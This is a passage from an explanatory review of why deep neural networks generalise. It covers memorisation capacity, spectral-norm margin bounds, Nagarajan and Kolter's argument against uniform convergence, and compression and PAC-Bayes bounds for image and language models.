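If each group has $g$ phrases, there are $N/g$ groups, and retrieving the stored numbers takes a number of weights proportional to $N/g$. Extracting the entries from a stored number takes $g$ steps, each with a fixed number of weights. The sum $N/g+g$ is smallest when $g=\sqrt N$, where it equals $2\sqrt N$.

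### Precision and the total number of bits

The weights in this construction must still hold at least $N$ bits, because a network that can produce all $2^N$ labellings of $N$ inputs needs at least $2^N$ different settings. Each long number in the lookup table holds about $\sqrt N$ labels, so it needs at least that many bits. With about $\sqrt N$ weights of about $\sqrt N$ bits each, the construction uses about $N$ bits in total, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

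For the labels of the 67,349 SST phrases, $\sqrt N$ is about 260. The construction would use a few hundred weights, multiplied by constants and logarithmic factors, and each weight would have hundreds of binary digits. Ordinary weights have 16 or 32. To be able to produce every labelling of the phrases, a network would need at least 2,105 weights at 32 bits each, or 4,210 at 16 bits. The estimate of 19,000 weights from Morris and colleagues' mostly 16-bit models is less than five times the 16-bit minimum, so ordinary training uses weights much more efficiently than a comparison with 260 suggests.

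Even with unlimited precision, a feed-forward ReLU network needs at least on the order of $\sqrt N$ weights to memorise $N$ arbitrary labels, because its VC dimension is at most proportional to the square of the number of weights. Kajitsuka and Sato extend this bound to Transformers by considering sequences that repeat a single word. The attention weights don't affect the output for these sequences, so the Transformer behaves like a feed-forward network.

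A Transformer's VC dimension depends heavily on the precision of its weights. With unlimited precision, a Transformer with a million weights can have a VC dimension on the order of $10^{12}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 16-bit weights, it has at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so its VC dimension can't exceed 16 million. A generalisation bound that assumes unlimited precision would therefore be far too pessimistic for any network that runs on a real computer, but even 16 million is much too high to give a useful bound for a dataset the size of SST.

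Kim and colleagues also worked out that if each weight has a fixed number of bits, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the amount of data. They found roughly this pattern in six-layer Transformers trained on up to 50,000 examples from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The size of the smallest model with a training error below 0.5% grew about linearly with the number of examples, with a slight curve on the smallest datasets. They suspect that fixed depth and precision explain the linear growth.

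Training also probably couldn't find the square-root solutions. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025) call these constructions unwieldy and point out that a network can't learn them with low-precision weights. They propose storing data in a way that needs more weights but much less precision in each.

In its simplest form, their memory is a single matrix. Each input $x$ has a random vector $e_x$ of length $d$, and each output $y$ has a random vector $u_y$. To store the fact that $x$ goes with $f(x)$, one adds the product $u_{f(x)}e_x^\top$ to the matrix:

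$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}e_x^\top.$$

Multiplying $W$ by $e_x$ gives $u_{f(x)}$ plus interference from the other stored pairs. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each pair interferes only a little, and the correct output still gets the highest score. Nichani and colleagues prove that the matrix's $d^2$ weights can store within logarithmic factors of $d^2$ pairs. A single step of gradient descent can produce this matrix, and a version with low-precision weights also works.

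The matrix needs a different output for every input, so it isn't suitable for coin-flip labels, where tens of thousands of phrases share two outputs. A version with a two-layer feed-forward network handles this case, and its capacity is also nearly proportional to its number of weights. Nichani and colleagues trained both kinds of memory and increased the number of pairs $N$ until accuracy fell below 99%. In both, the number of weights required grew in proportion to $N\log N$, which is much closer to a fixed number of bits per parameter than to a square root.

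## Bounds computed from the trained weights, and a case where they fail

A generalisation bound can avoid the random-label argument if it depends on the trained weights, because a network that has memorised noise may have very different weights from one that has learned a real pattern. Theorists proposed many such bounds after 2016. Most multiply the sizes of the network's weight matrices, then divide the product by how confidently the network classifies its training examples and by the square root of the number of examples.

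### Weight norms and margins

The *margin* of a network on an example is its score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so a negative margin means the network misclassifies the example. If a network scores a photograph of a cat at 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin is 3.

Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction, so a bound has to compare margins with the size of the weights. The usual measure of size is the *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. In a ReLU network, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most that distance times the product of the layers' spectral norms. If the product is 100, a margin of 3 guarantees an unchanged prediction only for input shifts smaller than 0.015, compared with 1.5 if the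 product is 1.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turn this comparison into a theorem. For ReLU networks and inputs of length at most $B$, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a small sampling term, it has the form

$$\text{true error}\le\text{share of training margins at or below }\gamma+\frac{B\,R}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

With high probability, this holds for every network and every positive $\gamma$ at once. $R$ is the network's *spectral complexity*,

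$$R=\left(\prod_i s_i\right)\left(\sum_i\left(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

where $s_i$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$. To get $b_i$, one measures how far each unit's incoming weights are from reference values fixed before training, often zero, and adds up these distances over the layer. The number of weights appears only inside the logarithms.

The product of norms comes from the proof, which replaces all the networks below a given size with a finite list that contains a close approximation of each one. A small error in approximating one layer can grow by a factor of $s_i$ in each later layer. A larger product therefore requires more precise approximations and a longer list, which allows a higher Rademacher complexity.

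This is still uniform convergence, but the bound on the generalisation gap varies with the ratio of complexity to margin. The theorem also covers random labels, so a network that fits them with a large margin must have a large $R$, while a network that fits real labels might have a small one.

### The comparison with random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels, without regularisation. In both runs, the product of the spectral norms tracked the gap between test and training error, while the ordinary length of the weight vector did not. Late in training, however, the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth.

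At the end of training, the raw margins were similar for true and random labels. After division by the spectral complexity, they were clearly smaller for random labels, which makes the bound higher for those labels. The normalised margins also ranked datasets plausibly. They were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where test error is high, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

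These comparisons only show relative size, so a bound can track the gap closely and still be thousands of times too large. Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the curves so that the two for random labels met, and they plotted distributions of margins instead of calculating a single guaranteed error rate. They leave open why SGD would find networks with large normalised margins.

### Bounds that grow with more data

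More training data lowers the test error, so it should also lower a bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST. They trained fully connected networks with layers of 1,024 units, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. They then computed two similar bounds, one by Bartlett and colleagues and one by Neyshabur and colleagues.

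Test error fell in proportion to about $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the network made about 63% fewer errors, but the bounds became nearly five times as large. The bounds grew because the product of spectral norms increased roughly in proportion to $n$, faster than the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator. Even a VC bound based on the number of weights, though enormous, shrinks as data is added.

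The result depends on the training settings, as Nagarajan and Kolter's other runs show:

| Network and batch size | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Several layers of 1,024 units, batch size 1 | $n^{-0.43}$ | $n^{0.68}$ |
| The same network, batch size 32 | $n^{-0.44}$ | $n^{-0.23}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $n^{-0.35}$ | $n^{-0.066}$ |

With larger batches, the bounds do fall as the training set grows, but with an exponent only about half that of the error. At a fixed 16,384 examples, increasing the batch size lowered the bounds about a hundredfold while test error rose slightly, so the bounds ranked the networks in the wrong order. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches make the weight updates noisier and move the weights further from their starting point.

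They also considered whether the bounds grow because training margins are much larger than test margins. This could happen if a network had a simple decision boundary but unusually high scores in a tiny region around each training example. Any bound on the difference between the margins would then have to be large too. On MNIST, however, the average difference shrank as $n^{-0.33}$, so this effect can't explain bounds that grow. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) also finds no strong evidence for it, and looks for the cause in uniform convergence itself.

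### A linear classifier that memorises noise harmlessly

Nagarajan and Kolter's main theorem is about a linear classifier that generalises almost perfectly, even though no two-sided uniform bound can show it. The example below uses simpler numbers but the same mechanism.

Each input has two parts, a signal and noise. The signal is a fixed vector $v$ for positive examples and $-v$ for negative ones, with a squared length of 0.0005. The noise has a million independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean zero and variance one millionth, so its squared length is almost exactly 1. The labels contain no errors, and the signal alone is enough to predict them.

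The classifier starts with its weights at zero and takes one gradient step on 1,000 examples, which adds each input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The signals reinforce each other and add up to $1{,}000\,v$. The noise vectors add up to a random-looking vector that contains a trace of every training example.

For a new positive example, the signal contributes $1{,}000\times0.0005=0.5$ to the score. Its noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights, so the noise contributes zero on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}000/1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.03. For a training example, the weights contain a copy of its noise, so the noise contributes its squared length, which is 1. Reversing the sign of that noise changes its contribution to $-1$.

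| Positive example | From the signal | From the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.5 | $0\pm0.03$ | about 0.5, correct |
| From the training set | 0.5 | $1\pm0.03$ | about 1.5, correct |
| From the training set, noise reversed | 0.5 | $-1\pm0.03$ | about $-0.5$, wrong |

Negative examples behave the same way with the signs swapped. A new example would have to be about 16 standard deviations from the average to be misclassified, so the true error is practically zero. The training error is zero, so the generalisation gap is also practically zero. But if $S'$ is the training set $S$ with all its noise reversed, the classifier gets every example in $S'$ wrong.

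### Why two-sided uniform bounds must be vacuous here

Normal noise is symmetric around zero, so $S'$ is exactly as likely to occur as $S$. A bound therefore can't exclude $S'$ as an unlikely sample, even though a good classifier fails completely on it.

Suppose a two-sided uniform bound guarantees, with 90% probability, that the error on a sample is within $\epsilon$ of the true error for every classifier in a class. The bound may fail on up to 10% of possible samples. To make it as tight as possible, let the class contain only the classifiers that this algorithm produces from the remaining samples.

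A random sample $S$ is among the remaining samples with probability at least 90%, and so is $S'$, because it has the same distribution. Both are therefore among them with probability at least 80%. In nearly all such cases, the classifier trained on $S$ has a true error near 0 and an error of 1 on $S'$. This classifier belongs to the class because $S$ is one of the remaining samples. Because $S'$ is too, the classifier's error on $S'$ must be within $\epsilon$ of its true error, so $\epsilon$ must be close to 1.

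A uniform bound has to exclude the same samples for every classifier in the class, and almost every sample is bad for some classifier. Excluding a different 10% of samples for each classifier would help, but the bound would no longer be uniform.

For any $\epsilon > 0$, the theorem shows that with enough noise dimensions the generalisation gap is at most $\epsilon$, while the tightest two-sided uniform bound is at least $1-\epsilon$. This goes further than the random-label experiment, which left open whether a bound could be useful if it covered only the functions that training reaches on real labels. Here the class contains only such functions, all with tiny true error, and the bound is still vacuous. The same reasoning applies to bounds whose value depends on the network, such as the spectral bounds.

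### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether an ordinary neural network can behave like this. They placed two classes of points on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.1. They then trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on $n$ points, with $n$ ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$.

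They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The points are spread uniformly over both spheres, so the new dataset has the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in it, even with about 60,000 points.

The decision boundary should run between the spheres. Near a training point, the learned boundary bulged far enough to misclassify the nearest point on the other sphere. Around new points, it mostly stayed between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale, which makes them generalise, but have small irregularities around the training data, which make uniform convergence bounds fail.

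Deleting the noise weights from the linear classifier would leave a simple classifier with a good bound, but that bound would not apply to the original. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that some successful bounds for compressed or otherwise modified networks may work because the modification removes such irregularities.

### How far the result reaches

Nagarajan and Kolter's paper won an Outstanding New Directions award at NeurIPS, although one reviewer did not think the claim in its title was correct (NeurIPS published reviews, 2019). In the title, Nagarajan and Kolter claim only that uniform convergence "may be unable" to explain generalisation, and their theorem does have important limits.

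The result applies only to two-sided bounds. The classifier's error on $S'$ is far above its true error, which is harmless because a user needs only an upper limit on the true error. A one-sided bound is trivially small for the class in the theorem, because if every classifier in it has a true error below $\epsilon$, none can have a true error more than $\epsilon$ above its error on any sample. But this doesn't explain generalisation, since it assumes the low true error that a bound is meant to establish. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge the limitation but argue that existing techniques can't easily exploit it. They also prove that PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually look one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

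The theorem also uses a different distribution for each sample size. As $n$ grows, the squared length of the signal shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the number of noise dimensions increases. If the distribution in the worked example stays fixed and the training set grows to 4,000 examples, the signal contributes 2 to each score. Reversing the noise then leaves a score of about 1, so the classifier labels those points correctly.

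With enough examples, an ordinary norm bound also works on this fixed distribution. For a linear classifier with inputs of length about 1, the bound's main term is $2\lVert w\rVert/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. The term is about 1.7 with 1,000 examples and about 0.3 with 100,000. So the theorem proves that uniform convergence can fail at any sample size, but not that it keeps failing on one problem as the data grows. The sphere experiment is better evidence of lasting failure, because its distribution and dimension stay fixed while the training set grows sixteenfold.

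Nagarajan and Kolter also say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which their examples leave out.

### When some labels are unpredictable

The classes in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples are perfectly separable, but Mikhail Belkin made a separate argument based on noisy labels. It relies mainly on a limit that Sterkenburg and colleagues state. If even the best possible classifier has an error of $q$, an interpolating classifier (one with zero training error) has a generalisation gap of at least $q$.

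With $q=0.1$, a bound of the form $C/\sqrt n$ with a fixed $C$ would fall below 0.1 once $n$ exceeded $100C^2$, and would then be false. For interpolating classifiers, $C$ must therefore grow at least as fast as $\sqrt n$. Belkin and colleagues found that the norms in bounds for kernel methods grow with the amount of data when labels are noisy. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example has the same growth without label noise.

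How much this weakens the bounds depends on $q$. With two classes and $q=0.1$, a bound of 0.15 would still be far better than guessing, although Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that such bounds are vacuous. With $q=0.4$, a useful bound would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.5. Few proofs of generalisation bounds are precise enough to achieve this, since overestimating the gap by a quarter would make the bound no better than guessing.

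Belkin remarked that the argument from Zhang and colleagues' experiments does not yet rule out data-dependent bounds, such as margin bounds.

### The dispute in 2026

Few theorists now expect uniform convergence to explain deep learning by itself. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls all such bounds, from VC dimension to spectral complexity, vacuous at practical scale. Peter Bartlett, who helped prove the spectral bound, wrote with colleagues in 2021 that uniform convergence alone cannot explain why interpolating methods perform well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland are more cautious in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). They see meaningful negative results and some positive signs, and consider it unclear whether the theory applies to practical networks.

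Stability bounds are an alternative, but the usual ones can also be vacuous for networks that interpolate, as *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) points out. The paper argues that the field needs a theorem separating the cases stability can explain from those it cannot.

Ebtekar and colleagues also argue that even a tight bound on the gap would solve only half the problem, because it would limit overfitting without identifying which small class of functions will fit the world. Their example uses functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, and three observations, in which 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The identity function $x$ fits these, and so does $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$. The first belongs to the class of straight lines and the second to the class of cubics that begin $x^3-4x^2$. Each class contains 361 functions,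 so the same learning-theory bound applies to both. But if the true function is the identity, the second class will usually fit a larger sample badly.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want theorists to ask different questions. They argue that a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging from work on solvable models, very wide or deep networks and simple empirical laws. It describes the training process and predicts average behaviour, as physics does, instead of proving worst-case guarantees. They accept the common view that networks favour simple functions, but think that explaining how this happens will require close study of training and of natural data.

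Their best practical example concerns the learning rate, the size of each training step. Theorists studying infinitely wide networks found that a network either keeps its initial features or learns new ones, depending on how the learning rate changes with width. The scaling rules that preserve feature learning also let engineers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. For Transformers trained on WikiText-2, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant across widths under these rules, but fell as width increased under the standard ones.

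That is a success for theory, built up over several papers and confirmed by experiment, and it counts against the view that deep learning theory has produced nothing useful. But it is much more modest than what theorists hoped for in 2016. Knowing the right learning rate does not bound a network's error on new data, and Simon and colleagues concede that the theory does not fully explain why the rules work at ordinary widths. They acknowledge that many researchers doubt a fundamental theory is possible or worth the effort. They also list as an open problem whether deep networks minimise some precise notion of complexity, which the spectral bounds tried to capture with weight norms.

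## Compression bounds that distinguish real labels from random ones

Compression bounds depend on how small a file the network can be rebuilt from, whereas spectral bounds depend on how large its weights are. A network that has learned a pattern may fit into a small file, but one can prove in a few lines that a network that has memorised random labels can't. Compression bounds therefore differ between real and random labels, and some give useful guarantees on real data.

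### Description length in place of class size

Suppose a researcher fixes a code before seeing the training data. The code gives each classifier $h$ on a list a binary name of $K(h)$ bits. The list can be infinite, but no name may be the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each name ends. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier on the list satisfies

$$\text{true error}(h)\le\text{training error}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

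Wilson gives a short proof. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. The proof gives each classifier its own $t$, chosen so that this bound equals $\delta\,2^{-K(h)}$, and solving for $t$ produces the square root. The theorem fails only if some classifier exceeds its own limit, and the chance of that is at most the sum of these bounds. This sum is at most $\delta$ because a one-bit name uses up half of all possible names, a two-bit name a quarter, and so on, so the numbers $2^{-K(h)}$ add up to at most 1.

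The list may contain functions that fit any labels at all. This costs nothing unless training returns one with a long name.

A simple sentiment classifier for SST could count the positive and negative words in a phrase, using a list of 210 words chosen from a fixed dictionary of 17,404. Each word takes 15 bits to identify and one more for its sign, so the list takes about 3,360 bits, or 5% of the number of training phrases. The bound then adds about 0.13 to the training error, assuming the phrases are independent. An ordinary network takes far more bits to describe. With word vectors of width 128, the vectors alone contain roughly 2.2 million weights, which take 35 million bits at 16 bits each. The bound then adds about 13, which makes it useless because the error rate cannot exceed 1.

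### Why fitted random labels can't be compressed

There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ inputs with two classes. Fewer than $2^{n-c+1}$ binary strings have $n-c$ bits or less, and each string can describe at most one labelling. Whatever the code, the share of labellings that it shortens by at least $c$ bits is therefore less than

$$\frac{2^{n-c+1}}{2^n}=2^{1-c}.$$

Fewer than one labelling in 500 can lose 10 bits, and fewer than one in 500,000 can lose 20.

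A network that fits the labels is itself a description of them, because anyone who has the inputs can run the network and read off the answers. So a network that fits $n$ coin flips almost certainly needs a file of about $n$ bits or more, however good the compression. With many examples, the term for $\delta$ is negligible, and the bound depends only on the ratio of $K$ to $n$:

| Description length | Amount added to the training error |
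|---|---|
| $K=n$ | 0.59 |
| $K=0.72n$ | 0.50 |
| $K=0.1n$ | 0.19 |
| $K=0.05n$ | 0.13 |

With random labels, the guarantee is therefore worse than guessing, and fitting only some of the labels doesn't help. Matching 75% of them takes at least about $0.19n$ bits, which adds 0.26 to a training error of 0.25 and gives a bound of 0.51. Pinsker's inequality implies that the bound is at least one half for every level of training error, though a lucky draw of labels might save a few bits and lower it slightly.

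PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one network to a probability distribution over networks. They replace $K\ln 2$ with the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which measures how far the distribution after training, $Q$, is from a prior $P$ fixed beforehand. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to networks that fit the training labels, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(S))$, where $P(S)$ is the prior probability of fitting them. These probabilities add up to 1 across all $2^n$ labellings, so they average $2^{-n}$. For nearly all random labels, the divergence is therefore again about $n\ln 2$ or more.

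### Compressing image classifiers

To get a short file, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, restricted training from the start. They kept the random initial weights $\theta_0$ and a fixed random matrix $P$, and adjusted only a short list of $d$ numbers $w$:

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw.$$

A program can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from a random seed, so the file needs to contain only $w$. The method then rounds each number in $w$ to one of a few levels, which are also adjusted during training, and uses a code that gives common levels fewer bits. If $w$ has 1,500 numbers that average 1.9 bits each, and there are seven levels, the file would take about 3,040 bits, including the table of levels.

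That is about the size of their best MNIST network, at 0.38 kilobytes. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so $K$ is about $0.05n$ and the simple formula would add 13 points to the training error. Lotfi and colleagues used a tighter PAC-Bayes formula and got a bound of 11.6% on the total error. Their other bounds, in percent and at 95% confidence, were:

| Dataset | Error from guessing | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on other images | Prior fitted to part of the data |
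|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 90 | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | not tested | 40.9 |

The figures in the last column are less impressive than they look, because nearly all the learning happened in a first stage that the bound doesn't cover. In that stage, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on part of the data. They then described the final network by its difference from that one and computed the bound on the rest of the data. They point out that this amounts to little more than measuring the error on held-out images. Wilson quotes the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 to show how tight such bounds can be, but the figure that covers all of training is 58.2%.

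Lotfi and colleagues also ran a version of the random-label test, training a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, each with 500,000 weights, on CIFAR-10 with its labels shuffled among the images. The bound was 100% for both networks, whatever the value of $d$. The networks couldn't fit the labels with few adjustable numbers, and once they had enough, the file was larger than the data. This matches the counting argument, since 50,000 random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, which brings the allowance alone to 1.07.

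On normal photographs, the convolutional network compressed better than the perceptron and had the lower bound, but when the pixels were shuffled it had the higher bound. The bound therefore reflects how well an architecture suits the data, which VC dimension can't measure.

The 58.2% error bound on CIFAR-10 is still far above the 14% test error of Zhang and colleagues' unregularised Inception network. The bound also applies only to a network trained to be compressible, and Lotfi and colleagues leave open how to relate that network to an ordinary one.

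### Language models

A language model's loss on a token is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave that token. This loss has no upper limit, but the theorem requires one. The usual remedy is to mix a little uniform guessing into the predictions so that no probability is close to zero. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Lotfi and other researchers extended the bound to real-valued losses in 2024 and shortened the description with a method called SubLoRA. SubLoRA combines the random-subspace idea with LoRA, which changes each weight matrix only by the product of two thin matrices. A second 2024 paper counted individual tokens, instead of whole documents, as the examples, which makes $n$ much larger. Wilson credits that paper with bounds for models with billions of weights.

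In 2025 Marc Finzi and others simplified the token-level bound. For a model trained on $T$ tokens with a vocabulary of $V$, it is

$$\text{loss on new text}\le\text{training loss}+C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,\qquad C\approx\frac{K\ln2}{T},$$

where $\Sigma$ depends on how much the loss varies. A common rule for getting the most from a computing budget is to train on 20 tokens per weight. If the file uses 4 bits per weight, $C$ is then 0.14. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound adds at least 2.0 to the training loss, compared with a loss of 10.8 for uniform guessing. At 1 bit per weight it adds at least 0.64.

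Finzi and others got their bounds by rounding trained weights to 4 bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reached about 1 bit per weight by describing the training process instead of the weights. A student model generates candidate training batches from a known random seed. A teacher model trained on real text selects one candidate, and the student trains on it. The compressed file records only which candidate was selected at each step. Anyone with the file can regenerate the candidates, repeat the training and get an identical student.

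Each selection takes a number of bits roughly equal to the divergence between teacher and student. A batch that is eight times as likely under the teacher as under the student takes about 3 bits to pick out, and almost none are needed when the two models agree. The length of the file therefore doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. Among models trained to the same loss, larger ones had shorter descriptions. This improves on the 2022 image bounds, which favoured small networks even though large ones usually generalise better. For models with up to billions of weights, trained at 20 tokens per weight, the bound improved with size and was better than the one obtained by assuming 4-bit rounding with no loss of accuracy.

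Qiu and colleagues also compared data with and without structure. A model trained for one pass over random strings had a very short description because it had learned almost nothing. Its training loss would also have stayed high, so the bound guarantees little. When they repeated 100 million tokens of text for several epochs, the model's description grew faster than its training loss fell, and the bound was best after about one epoch.

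The guarantee applies to the student but not to the teacher. The file would take too long to produce in practice, so Qiu and colleagues calculated its length instead.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bounded the accuracy of a fine-tuned language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights, by rewarding it for answers that a program could check. They then trained a second copy to imitate the fine-tuned model while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values.

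On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9–51% and came within 6–11% of the compressed model's measured accuracy. On mathematics, with 456,285 training questions, the penalty for description length was at most about 8%. Under Zhu and colleagues' theorem, a penalty of that size implies an update of less than a kilobyte.

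The update can be so short because the 4 billion original weights don't count towards its length. They belong to the code, which has to be fixed independently of the training questions. This independence is hard to check with public datasets, since the original model may have been trained on some of the questions. Even if the condition holds, the bound only covers what fine-tuning added.

### A bound for Transformers that learn a simpler Transformer

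In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) take a more theoretical approach. They assume that a "teacher" Transformer computes the correct labels exactly, and that a "student" at least as large fits every training example. Both have fixed-precision weights and activations, and neither has information about word positions, except in an extension with local attention. The main theorem also assumes that the training strings are uniformly random.

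The student doesn't learn by gradient descent. Its weights are drawn at random until they fit the training set, which is the same idealisation as in the argument that treats random weights as a prior. A simple teacher can be embedded in a large student in many ways, so random drawing is relatively likely to find a function like it. Let $D$ be the width and $L$ the number of layers, with subscripts for teacher and student. For a fixed precision and alphabet, the number of training strings needed grows roughly as

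$$L_tD_t^2+D_sD_t(L_s+L_t)+D_s.$$

For a learner that may return any student that fits the data, the bound grows as $L_sD_s^2$. Making the student ten times as wide multiplies this bound by about 100, but the previous bound by at most 10. There is no useful guarantee for random labels, because a teacher that fits $n$ random binary labels takes about $n$ bits to describe.

The theorem also covers strings longer than any in training if the training strings exceed a threshold length. Just above the threshold, lengthening the training strings helps far more than adding new ones. With a two-letter alphabet and a threshold of 10, lengthening them from 10 letters to 20 cuts the number required at least 512-fold.

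In experiments with ordinary training, harder target functions did require more and longer strings, while the student's size had little effect. Henry and colleagues say the theorem's constants are too large to give realistic numerical bounds, so it describes how requirements grow but can't provide a useful guarantee for a particular Transformer.

### Wilson's case that older theory was enough

Wilson explains the random-label results using the countable-class bound and PAC-Bayes. On this view, a learning method needs a class of functions flexible enough to fit anything and a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some functions that doesn't rule out the others.

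The polynomial with terms up to $x^{150}$ has such a preference. The penalty on a coefficient of $x^{20}$ is about 500,000 times the penalty on an equal coefficient of $x$, so the fit uses high powers only when they are needed to match the data. The same penalty, read as a prior, makes functions with large high-order coefficients improbable, so a code based on that prior gives them long codewords. In a related test, Wilson fitted polynomials to between 10 and 100 points from three curves. For every curve and sample size, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that rose with the power did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same order.

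These examples, and the Gaussian process that reproduces the partial-corruption experiment, show that neural networks aren't the only models that can fit noise and still generalise from real data. They are weaker evidence about why neural networks can do this. The polynomial's preference is written into its penalty, whereas nobody designed a deep network's preference. Wilson grants that researchers are only beginning to understand how scale and other factors shape that preference.

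Compression bounds also have trouble with *benign interpolation*, in which a method fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts well. Suppose that a random share $q$ of binary labels is wrong and a network fits them all. Its description must then include the errors, which take about $nH(q)$ bits, where

$$H(q)=-q\log_2q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

For $q=0.1$ this is $0.47n$ bits, and the bound is at least 0.40. For $q=0.2$ it is $0.72n$ bits, and the bound is no better than guessing. Belkin's argument about noisy labels only requires the bound to be at least $q$, so compression bounds are much looser here than they have to be.

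A network that ignored the errors could have a much better guarantee. With $q=0.1$ and a description of $0.05n$ bits, the bound would be $0.10+0.13=0.23$. The theory therefore accounts for the pattern a network learns, but not for why also memorising the errors does so little harm.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, answer that second question for linear regression. They split the fitted function into a simple part that makes the predictions and a "spiky" part that absorbs the noise. The spiky part is harmless if the data vary strongly in only a few directions and weakly in very many others, because the noise is then spread so thinly over the weak directions that it barely affects a new prediction. They conjecture that deep networks can be split in a similar way.

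### Whether a simple function needs a simple world

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that compression bounds can be non-vacuous, but they object to the explanation built on these bounds, that networks generalise because they prefer simple functions. They argue that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual function to good predictions.

Their main reason is that the length of a description depends on the code. Before seeing any data, someone could give a one-bit name to an extremely complicated function, and that function would count as simple under the bound. The theorem would still be true, because it requires only that few functions have short names (at most $2^k$ with $k$ bits or fewer), whether or not those functions are simple in any ordinary sense. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about classes, since a small class of very complicated functions has just as good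 a guarantee as a small class of simple ones.

In their view, a compression bound is tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen code. Lotfi and colleagues attribute these short descriptions to the large amount of structure in real datasets, but Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this assumption needs defending.

The objection applies less to the bound than to the explanation. If a network fits the training data and has a short description, the guarantee follows without assuming that the world is simple. One can check whether a short description exists for each dataset, and the shuffled-label test shows that the check can fail. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that classical theory has a similar gap, because no theorem ensures that a small class contains a good classifier. There is still no explanation for why gradient descent on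 photographs or text so often finds functions with short descriptions in a code that nobody designed for such data.

Wilson's 2025 paper anticipates parts of this. It stresses that the prior doesn't have to be correct, since a bad one only loosens the bound. For the choice of code, it cites a theorem that switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most the length of a translator. That is typically kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. This argument works well for large language models but poorly for small datasets. Adding 2 kilobytes to the 0.38-kilobyte MNIST network would raise the allowance in the simple formula from 13 points to 33.

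Wilson also cites evidence that neural networks and real-world data both favour functions with short programs. If so, the match between them is an empirical fact, which leaves open how widely it holds. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several justifications for preferring simplicity. One is a general principle that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe. Another is that people may collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns.

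They also consider giving up on a general principle and studying one domain at a time. They describe work by the philosophers Batterman and Woodward, who argue that photographs have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Other research they cite finds that the simplicity bias of standard ReLU networks suits image classification but not some tasks with tabular data. The parity experiments on bit strings also suggest that the best architecture depends on the task, since the LSTMs and the Transformers each learned the kind of parity that the other could not.

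## What networks learn when some or all labels are wrong

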